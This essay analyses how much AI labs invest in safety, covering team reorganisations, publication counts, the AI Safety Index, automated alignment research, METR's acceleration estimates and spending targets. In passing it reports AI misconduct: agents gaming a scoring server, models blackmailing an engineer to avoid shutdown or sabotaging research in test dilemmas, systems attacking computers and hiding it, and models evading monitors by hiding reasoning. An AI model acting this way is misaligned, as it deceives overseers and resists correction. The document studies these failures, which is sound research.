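Critics see OpenAI's history as a loss of safety effort. In its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the Future of Life Institute urged the company to "rebuild lost safety team capacity". A separate safety team has a leader who can argue for people and chips, and it can work on problems that no product needs solved this year. It can also object to a launch without opposing its own manager's plans. Critics of the July 2026 merger say a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay or block a product.

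OpenAI argues that safety researchers do more good when they work alongside the people building the model. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that integration would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The Next Web adds that a central risk team can become where colleagues file warnings and then ignore them, and that many security organisations have moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason. There is also a technical argument for integration, which is that if a model learns to cheat because of how its training rewards it, someone on the training team has the best chance of noticing and fixing the reward.

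The history of OpenAI's Superalignment team poses a problem for both supporters and critics of separate alignment teams. The team didn't get the chips it asked for, despite being separate, but its members lost whatever bargaining power they had as a group when OpenAI broke it up.

The August 2026 slowdown is some evidence for OpenAI's side, because the company held back its largest training run only weeks after the merger. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had said who made the decision. If Jain's staff recommended the slowdown and research managers accepted it, the new structure worked as Chen said it would. If Sam Altman ordered it after a month of bad publicity, the episode is weak evidence of how the structure handles a warning that nobody outside the company has heard.

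The most direct test would track how staff spend their time after a reorganisation. Suppose a lab splits a safety team of 30 among six product and training teams. A year later all 30 still have "safety" in their job titles, but they spend 40% of their time on ordinary launch work. The lab has lost the equivalent of 12 full-time safety researchers, though its safety headcount is unchanged. If engineers in those six teams have meanwhile taken on safety work equivalent to 20 full-time jobs, the lab has a net gain of eight. Critics would be right in the first case and the lab in the second, but an outsider couldn't tell from an organisation chart which had happened.

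A lab could settle much of this by publishing how many hours its staff spend on safety before and after a reorganisation, with alignment research counted separately. The separate figure matters because safety staff embedded in other teams are likely to drop long-term research first when a launch is close. If a lab doesn't publish these figures, outsiders could look for evidence in the job advertisements in Epoch AI's archive. If safety work is spreading through OpenAI, its advertisements for training and product engineers should increasingly list safety as a duty.

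## Published research and outside safety ratings

Outsiders can count a lab's publications or grade its public record without the lab's help. Unlike any compute figure, these measures cover several labs at once and go back years. Their main weakness is that labs decide what to publish and have good commercial reasons to share safety research while keeping capability research secret.

### Counting three labs' publications

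In January 2026 Lennart Finke tried to measure what share of three labs' published research concerns safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Finke collected the titles and dates with a program, then used Gemini Flash 3, a Google language model, to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to one or zero, so each title counted as either safety or not.

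For each lab, Finke then fitted a curve made of joined straight segments to estimate the chance that a publication from a given time was about safety. The method assumes this chance changes gradually, so each estimate also draws on publications from neighbouring years.

Anthropic's safety share showed a "very robust" downward trend, while OpenAI's was rising. DeepMind's was also rising slightly, although much of its work concerned applications and experimental capabilities. These trends did not match what Finke had described as a common view in the AI safety community, that Anthropic devotes the most resources to safety, with OpenAI and DeepMind roughly level behind it. Finke concluded that Anthropic owed its reputation mostly to the period around 2023, and that someone judging only current output might rank it level with OpenAI.

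The samples are too small to support a firm ranking. They average about six OpenAI posts and 17 Anthropic posts a year. If half of 17 posts were about safety, a 90% confidence interval based on that year alone would run from roughly 30% to 70%. Including neighbouring years narrows the interval, but Finke acknowledged that the labs' 90% intervals still overlapped or nearly did.

Finke also warned that the three labs' publications aren't equivalent. A post on a company's front page differs from an entry in an index of papers, and OpenAI seems to have a higher bar for posts than Anthropic. Anthropic's decline might also only reflect more posts from its product teams, such as the one behind the programming tool Claude Code.

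### What readers objected to

Finke reposted the count on a forum, where one reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site. Finke's program had apparently checked only the main research page. Suppose that page has 30 posts in a year, 10 of them about safety, and the alignment site has another 20 safety posts. Safety's share is 33% without the second site and 60% with it. If Anthropic's researchers shifted more of their safety posts to the second site, Finke's method would show a decline even while they published more. The same mistake could affect a future count of OpenAI's posts, since OpenAI launched its own alignment blog in December 2025.

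Another reader objected that DeepMind does a lot of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini language models. A lab can publish a science paper without helping its competitors build a better chatbot, so these papers increase DeepMind's total output and lower the share that is about safety. That lower share doesn't show that the people working on Gemini neglect safety.

Finke had expected labs to publish successful capability research eventually, perhaps six months late. The most serious objection came from a reader, who replied that frontier labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, though many still publish commercially useful safety research.

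Publishing safety work more readily than capability work inflates every lab's apparent safety share, possibly by a lot. If a lab completes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects in a year, and publishes eight of the safety projects and nine of the capability projects, safety is 10% of its research but 47% of its publications. If the lab becomes more secretive and publishes only four of the capability projects, safety's share of publications rises to 67%, although its researchers are doing the same work.

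OpenAI's rising share could therefore reflect more safety research, more secrecy about capabilities, or both. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of large AI models became less transparent in 2025, after improving the year before. Secrecy is thus a plausible factor, but a general measure of transparency can't show how much capability research any one lab withheld.

One reader rejected Finke's attempt to measure the labs' safety share, arguing that none of their safety work could stop their systems from killing everyone. This reader thought the world would be slightly safer without safety teams, because campaigners would find it easier to get the labs shut down. A high safety share won't reassure someone who holds that view, however accurately Finke measures it.

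Finke responded by publishing Gemini's classifications, which let others check or correct them, and said a second version seemed necessary to include the missing site. In the forum version, Finke also called the count accurate but doubted that it measured what it was meant to, and suggested counting preprints instead of blog posts and weighting each by its number of authors. The version on Finke's own site later gained a link to the code but kept the original figures. Without a corrected count, the apparent decline at Anthropic is weak evidence that the company shifted its research away from safety.

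### Which safety topics companies publish on

Larger studies have examined what companies' safety papers are about. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 papers about safety or reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities.

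Strauss and colleagues found that corporate research increasingly concentrates on work before a model's release, chiefly alignment and testing, and that companies were paying less attention to problems that appear once people use the models, such as bias. They also found little research on high-risk uses in medicine and finance, on misinformation, or on features that make products persuasive or addictive.

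A shift towards alignment research is good news to people worried that future AI systems will escape human control. Others worry about harms happening this year, such as a chatbot giving a patient bad advice. To them, the shift means companies are neglecting the harms they are best placed to study, since they hold the records of how customers use their models. A lab could satisfy either group without changing its total safety effort.

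About one in eight papers in the full sample concerned safety or reliability. That figure doesn't measure how much of the labs' research is on safety, because the sample includes universities and its corporate part, like Finke's count, leaves out unpublished capability research.

An earlier study sorted only the labs' own work. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found 80 relevant papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorted them into nine approaches and asked which areas companies had little incentive to pursue. It identified three:

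- **Multi-agent safety:** the risks that arise when many AI systems interact.
- **Model organisms of misalignment:** models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour.
- **Safety by design:** building systems whose structure guarantees certain safety properties.

By 2026 Anthropic's Fellows Program covered model organisms, and staff from Anthropic and OpenAI were mentoring outside researchers on the subject. A gap in the published literature can therefore close within two years, even where companies seemed to have little reason to fill it.

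### The AI Safety Index

The best-known outside rating is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from current harms to corporate governance. It uses public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and survey responses from five of the companies.

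Seven outside experts graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. They gave each company a letter grade in each domain they covered, judging it against a written standard instead of against the other companies, and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F, and averaged them to get each company's score in each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

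Research effort matters most in the Existential Safety domain, which covers preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Its four indicators cover a company's strategy, its monitoring of models used internally, the safety research it publishes, and its support for outside researchers. If a reviewer gave all four equal weight, the published research would determine about 4% of a company's overall score.

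For the publication indicator, the institute used a list compiled by Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks labs' safety practices. The list covers technical research relevant to extreme risks, such as interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, but not papers on hallucinations or the technical documents that accompany new models. The institute added entries for missing companies and extended the list from July 2025 to the end of May 2026.

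| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–May 2026 | Existential Safety grade | Overall grade (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | D+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | D+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | D | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | F | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | F | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | F | D- (0.87) |
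| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | F | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | F | F (0.33) |

Anthropic's listed safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, while Finke found that safety's share of its posts fell. DeepMind's listed safety papers fell from 13 to nine, while Finke's estimate of its safety share rose slightly. Both results could be right, because safety's share can fall even as a lab publishes more safety papers, if its other publications grow faster. But Finke's count missed one of Anthropic's sites, and the institute's list has a different compiler for its last ten months. The figures can therefore support claims that either lab's safety research is growing or that it is shrinking.

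The institute doesn't calculate a share, so hidden capability research doesn't distort its count, but the count also can't show how a lab divides its effort.

The indicator for outside support relies mainly on programmes and offers that companies have announced. Anthropic and OpenAI offer mentoring and free use of their models, usually about $1,000 worth at Anthropic and up to that amount at OpenAI. The institute also lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, but its link for that figure leads to another organisation's website, not Google's. It found no formal mentoring or grant programme at the other six companies, but noted that four of them (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) release models that researchers can download and study in depth.

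Reviewers found that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy for keeping very advanced AI safe. Those companies still scored higher in this domain than the rest, roughly a D rather than an F, because of their years of published safety research and their support for outside researchers.

Some reviewers also doubted the research itself. One argued that interpretability is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Another objected to relying on alignment, arguing that some of the worst harms so far have come from models that were too eager to please their users or obeyed malicious ones. A reviewer with these views could reasonably give a low grade to a lab that publishes a lot, so the grade reflects what reviewers think of the research as well as how much effort the lab puts in.

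The survey asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked on each of their safety research teams. Of the five companies that replied, only Z.ai gave a number, reporting at least 10 staff working on immediate product safety. OpenAI and Anthropic described their teams without giving their sizes. Z.ai has no papers on the institute's list, so a publication count can completely miss a company's safety team.

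Small changes in the grades mean little. OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+, in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Its new score is 0.03 lower and earned a C. The institute has since added two indicators and a reviewer, which could easily account for a change of that size. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is harder to dismiss, though the new indicators could explain part of it, and xAI didn't return the latest survey.

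### Replies from labs and critics

OpenAI responded to the December 2025 edition by saying, "We invest heavily in frontier safety research," according to NBC News' *Leading AI companies' safety practices are falling short, new report says*. OpenAI also cited its safeguards and its testing with independent experts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety and governance "at pace with capabilities". xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what seemed to be an automated message.

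Neither OpenAI, which said "heavily," nor DeepMind, which said "at pace," gave an amount. DeepMind's statement is more interesting because it implies that safety effort should grow as fast as capability. The company could support it by publishing how its safety staff and compute have grown compared with the rest of its research.

Mistral, which came last in July 2026, told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their models openly. The complaint is partly fair, because companies score higher on many of the indicators if they write policies and control access to their models. But reviewers knew that Mistral's models were open to outside researchers, and openness doesn't explain why the company had no published safety framework and no listed safety papers.

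Critics of the Index can also point to the views of the people behind it. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent reviewers share its concerns. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned a United Nations conference about AI that same week. Researchers who expect less danger might have given higher grades for Existential Safety or left the domain out.

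This objection applies more to the letter grades than to the evidence. The institute publishes the material it gave reviewers, so a sceptic can ignore the grades and use the publication counts. But it keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether the reviewers agreed or whether one severe grader pulled down an average.

The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and he took their growing participation as a sign that they cared. Companies may well care about a public grade, but they could improve it by publishing a whistleblowing policy or a clearer framework, which takes far fewer resources than moving thousands of chips to alignment research.

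### What safety frameworks promise about research

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks of 12 companies and found that their measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped". The frameworks typically describe open research directions where they should describe safeguards. Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance.

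A promise to develop a safeguard commits a company to some research, but not to a particular budget. Either two part-time researchers or a team of 200 could be "developing" it. The vagueness is partly justified, because nobody yet knows how to control a system much more capable than people, so a lab can't specify the method. But it could still say how many people and chips it will devote to finding one.

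Anthropic's current policy goes somewhat further. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company publishes a roadmap of "ambitious but achievable" goals for reducing risk, and its regular risk reports must discuss any goals it missed. This lets outsiders judge results, which may matter more than spending. But Anthropic chooses the goals, so it could set easy ones and meet them with little research.

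### What counts and grades miss

Publication counts don't measure quality. A short post and a two-year project each add one to the total, even if the post repeats a known result and the project changes how labs train their models. Weighting papers by number of authors, as Finke suggests, would capture some of the difference in effort. But it would also credit a lab for university researchers who did most of the work on a joint paper, unless they were counted separately.

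Publication counts also leave out safety research that labs don't publish. Some of it should stay private, because a detailed account of a safeguard can help people get around it. In other cases, a company may refuse permission to publish. Finke reported hearing from safety researchers at DeepMind that it had become harder to get resources or approval to publish. A fall in DeepMind's count could therefore reflect a cut in resources for safety research, or only stricter approval of papers while researchers do as much work as before.

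Safety grades also depend on what companies disclose. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor safety practices from limited disclosure, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. A secretive lab with a large alignment team could therefore receive the same F as a lab with no alignment team.

Neither published research nor outside safety ratings show how much a lab spends on safety. At the rate implied by one week in July 2026, Anthropic's safety compute would cost roughly $1.4 billion a year. Its eight listed papers in the first five months of 2026 amount to about 19 a year, or more than $70 million of compute per paper. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the compute supports work the list doesn't include, such as testing new models and running experiments that never become papers. Anthropic could cut much of that work without publishing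 fewer papers.

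## AI tools for alignment research, and what added effort has achieved

A lab that wants more alignment research can now give the work to AI agents instead of hiring people. Agents cost little per hour and can start the same day. Headcount is therefore a weaker guide to safety effort than it used to be. Agents also make it easier to see what extra effort achieves, because an experiment they run has a known cost and usually ends in a score.

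### How an AI system does alignment research

In automated alignment research, AI systems carry out most of the research under human direction. People choose a failure to fix, such as flattering users, and a way to score any fix. An agent then searches the literature, proposes a method, writes the code and the training data, and trains a test model. It sends the result to a scoring program, reads the score and tries again. Finally, people check the best methods, ideally on models and tasks the agent did not work with.

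In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on one problem. Each copy had an isolated workspace, but they shared a forum, a code store and a server that scored their ideas. According to Neuronfeed, the researchers gave each copy a different starting prompt so that they wouldn't all converge on the same solution.

Labs also use AI systems to audit a model's behaviour, since nobody has time to read every transcript. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) mentions one such tool, Petri, which measures common failures such as deception and flattery. Anthropic released Petri as open-source software in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, such as the model finding evidence of fraud at the company it works for. An auditor model then plays the user, makes up the company's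 emails and software, and holds a long conversation with the model under test. A judge model scores the transcript. In the first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models in 111 such situations.

Two months later Anthropic released Bloom, which starts from a behaviour instead of a situation, writes many different tests for that behaviour, and estimates how often it occurs. Both tools are free, so a university group can audit a model for little more than the price of running it. A compute figure for Anthropic would not include that benefit.

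In an automated audit, the judge may share the blind spots of the model it is judging, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than it otherwise would. These audits are much more useful for finding failures than for showing that a model has none.

### Two experiments from 2026

The nine agents in the April experiment worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied in 2023. A weak model teaches a stronger one, the student, and the score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. Suppose the teacher gets 50% on a test and the student would get 80% if it learned from correct answers. If the student reaches 57% with only the teacher's help, it has recovered 7 of the 30 points, or 23%.

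Two of Anthropic's researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents raised this to 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $22 per agent-hour, including model training. Anthropic's Fellows Program pays about $96 an hour for a 40-hour week, not counting compute. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic charts the agents' progress from the humans' result, and the $22 figure leaves out the time people spent setting up the problem.

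Neuronfeed reports that the agents' best method transferred better to mathematics tasks, where it recovered 94% of the gap, than to coding tasks, where it recovered 47%. The student had only about 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the teacher about half a billion. The Decoder reports that the gains disappeared when Anthropic tried the method in production. The agents also gamed the scoring in ways that Anthropic's researchers had not anticipated, which is a concern in a study of how to supervise AI.

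In August Anthropic moved on to more practical problems. It had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for 10 kinds of alignment failure, one kind at a time. For privacy violations, for instance, Claude had to improve scores on three benchmarks. Claude found fixes for all 10 kinds of failure without making the models less capable.

Ten out of ten is impressive, and these are failures that real users encounter. But a public benchmark gives an agent a fixed target, and a model can learn to pass a test without learning the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Whether a fix also works in situations unlike the benchmark matters more than the score, and the April experiment suggests that it may not.

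Anthropic concluded from the April experiment that AI can already automate research on problems where a computer can grade the results. The bottleneck would then move from thinking of ideas and running experiments to designing good evaluations. If that is right, a lab could run ten times as many agents and still make slow progress on failures that nobody knows how to measure.

### Labour that a lab can reassign overnight

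An AI agent can switch from improving models' coding to interpretability research as soon as its instructions change, because the same model does both jobs. The people who choose problems, design tests and check results can't move nearly as quickly, and someone who has spent five years making models better at coding can't become an interpretability researcher in a few days. If safety's share of the compute for AI-driven research at Anthropic really was 12% in July, safety may already get a larger share of AI labour than of other resources.

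The best outside evidence of how much this labour is worth is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

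METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

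METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

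Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason, since publishing such information would make the race worse, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. In METR's favour, it does not seem to have gone looking for this answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

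METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capability research. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that part of the review midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling of overall progress implies that AI has multiplied research labour by much more than two. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment.

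1. A model's capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods. If compute grows at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so labour is only one input to better methods. If labour and experiments matter about equally, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
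3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times the old amount.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of around 12 times, which is consistent with the calculation. But people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up, and every step of the calculation assumes that the gains did not come from extra experiment compute.

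### Tadepalli's reply

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes exactly that objection. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but researchers also use compute to test ideas. If AI lets them produce more ideas worth testing, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group:

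progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour includes human and AI work, and R&D compute means the compute used to test ideas. Both exponents are below one, so adding either input alone has diminishing returns. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles progress.

| Change | Calculation | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Labour doubles, compute stays the same | 2^0.55 | 1.46 times |
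| Compute doubles, labour stays the same | 2^0.45 | 1.37 times |
| Both double | 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 | 2 times |

The formula also shows why a lab would want to raise both labour and compute. The benefit of one more chip rises with the ratio of labour to compute. If agents double the labour, a lab that can get more chips at the same price should therefore keep adding them until compute has doubled too. Labour then gets 55% of the credit and compute 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article by an AI model, summarises how Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, which attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, and leaves 20% unexplained.

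The weakest assumption is that the price of compute stays constant. Chips are scarce, and a lab that can't buy more has to take them from customers or training runs. Barlark reports Tadepalli's own estimate that the full 80% would be attributable to AI only if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling. The full 80% could also be attributable to AI if Anthropic had moved chips to experiments so slowly that it had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe, since frontier labs probably think hard about how to allocate compute every month.

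METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic moved chips to experiments only because agents had made experiments more worthwhile, then neither increase would have happened without the agents, and both can be attributed to AI. Tadepalli's division is more useful for deciding what to regulate, because it implies that a limit on R&D compute would slow the acceleration even if nobody restricted the agents.

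The same arithmetic applies when a lab moves resources to alignment. Suppose agents do nearly all the research labour at a lab, 10% of them work on safety, and safety gets 6% of R&D compute. If the lab doubles the number of safety agents but not their compute, safety research goes 46% faster and capability research about 6% slower. If it also doubles safety's compute, safety research goes twice as fast and capability research about 9% slower. But the exponents describe capability research. If alignment depends more on thinking and less on experiments, with a labour exponent of 0.8, doubling the agents alone would speed it up by 74%.

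### Would labs give this labour to alignment?

Labs say they will automate alignment research. OpenAI planned to do this in 2023, and Anthropic now says it is increasingly important if safety is to keep pace with AI that builds itself. The $18,000 price is trivial to a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a week on compute. Labs also have selfish reasons to do it, because agents that attack other companies' computers or cover up forbidden actions are a liability to their owner.

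The first reason for doubt is competition for chips. Under the formula, better agents make every chip more valuable to capability teams, so safety teams face stiffer competition for chips just when they could use more. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly lost out to other teams in this way in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic has warned investors that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve AI, and a manager who believes that will find it hard to keep thousands of agents on alignment when a rival releases a better model.

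Even an equal division of AI agents between alignment and capability research could widen the gap between the two, because agents may also be less useful for alignment. Many capability tasks have clear scores, such as whether a program runs or a proof checks, but the alignment problems that worry people most, such as whether a model is hiding its intentions, do not.

Labs will probably give alignment research far more AI labour than it gets now, because AI labour is so cheap. It is much less clear whether alignment's share of that labour will rise. A lab can also reverse an allocation as quickly as it made it, so a high share in one week would be weak evidence of a lasting commitment.

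### What better alignment training achieved

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence of what alignment effort can do. Anthropic had found that in fictional dilemmas, models sometimes did terrible things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues traced the problem mostly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, while in the dilemmas the model acted as an agent with tools.

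They trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with responses that reason about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
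| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Showing the model thousands of examples of good behaviour barely helped, but examples that explained why the behaviour was good helped a great deal. The advice set matched the result of the largest set with 28 times less data. Claude drafted each response in the advice set and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19%, nearly as high as with no added training.

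The advice set is also better evidence of real improvement because it differs from the tests, which put the AI rather than a user in the dilemma. The model trained on advice did best on a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on dilemmas similar to the tests, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations, so the blackmail test alone was not enough to show that the problem was solved.

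In separate experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. The team acknowledges that its experiments mainly used small and mid-sized models, and that these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

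The lesson for a manager dividing a budget is that the kind of data mattered more than the amount. Training on three million tokens cost very little, but finding out which three million to use was expensive because it took many failed variants, researchers' time and a good set of tests.

### A less hopeful judgement from the same company

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic has been investigating real incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked people's computers or tried to hide what they had done.

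The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carries over to new situations and some doesn't, and that it is hard to tell which without testing. Lindsey's judgement covers a wider range of behaviour and newer models, but it is a summary of experience, not a measured rate. His team also has an interest in the conclusion, since poor generalisation is a reason to fund interpretability. I still give his judgement considerable weight, because an Anthropic employee has little to gain from saying that Anthropic's training often falls short.

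According to the update, the team also used to work mainly towards a full understanding of how models function, but now favours research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for testing methods on tasks connected to concrete safety goals, and cites a case at Anthropic where a simple way of adjusting a model's internal activity worked better than complex ones.

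Neither change would affect the share of resources counted as safety work, since the same people use similar resources. Both probably make this year's work more productive. The risk is that nobody does the slower research that might be needed for a much stronger model.

### Does alignment work make models more capable?

If alignment research also makes models more capable, extra safety spending partly speeds up the capability progress it is meant to keep up with. Training on human feedback is the classic example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, this extra training took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

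Feedback training made the models more useful without necessarily making them know more. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4's results on a set of exams before and after feedback training, and the average score rose only from 73.7% to 74.0%. But customers pay for usefulness, and labs spend that money on chips for the next model, so the commercial spillover was probably much larger than the exam scores suggest.

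In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues, several of them at the Center for AI Safety, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. They combined each model's scores on standard capability tests into a single number, then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it across many models. Many benchmarks correlated closely, including well-known tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, but others, such as tests of bias, did not.

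A lab could raise its score on the first kind of benchmark just by training a bigger model, then present the result as safety progress. The study's correlation could just as easily arise because capability raises the safety score, so it doesn't show that safety research makes models more capable.

Researchers have since become more careful about this. Anthropic's August experiment checked capability alongside each alignment benchmark, and Kutasov and colleagues judged their methods on tests unlike the training data. But alignment and capability are still hard to separate, as the experiment with nine agents shows. Its score measures how much of a strong model's ability a weak teacher can bring out. A general solution would help people supervise AI systems smarter than themselves, but it would also help a lab train more capable models on tasks that nobody can grade. Economic models of the split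 between alignment and capability research include the size of such spillovers as a parameter, but nobody has measured it well.

### What more effort would buy

For known failures that a computer can grade, a little extra effort has achieved a lot. A modest dataset cut the rate of blackmail and similar behaviour from 22% to about 1%, and agents did most of the work of producing fixes for 10 kinds of failure. However, a lab chose to publish these results, and a list of successes overstates what the average project achieves. No lab appears to have published how doubling its safety budget affected its models' alignment.

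Newer models may also be harder to monitor. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI reported its Astra model's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Reading that reasoning is one of the cheapest ways to catch misbehaviour. If this method stops working, a lab will have to spend more on other methods to catch as much as it does now.

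Good results on current models may not be strong evidence about later ones either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) says he thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. If he is right, extra effort may be most valuable in developing tests for failures that current models rarely show. That work depends on people who can work out what to measure, and a lab can't quickly double their number.

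## How much should go to safety: targets and economic models

Anyone who proposes a target for safety spending has to rely on judgement or a mathematical model, because there is no good evidence of what a larger safety budget would achieve. One proposal would give safety a third of AI research budgets, and another would give it a quarter of a lab's compute. In one economist's model, the right amount for the United States to spend is about 16% of GDP. These figures are shares of different totals, and they rest on different guesses about how much danger a given amount of safety research removes.

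### A third of the research budget

The best-known target comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 25 researchers that *Science* published in May 2024. The paper called on major technology companies and public funders to put "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" into safety and ethical use, which it described as comparable to what these organisations spend on capabilities.

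They first argue that safety research is neglected, citing estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. They also argue that developers can't solve the open safety problems just by training bigger models, so somebody has to work on them directly. And they think being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

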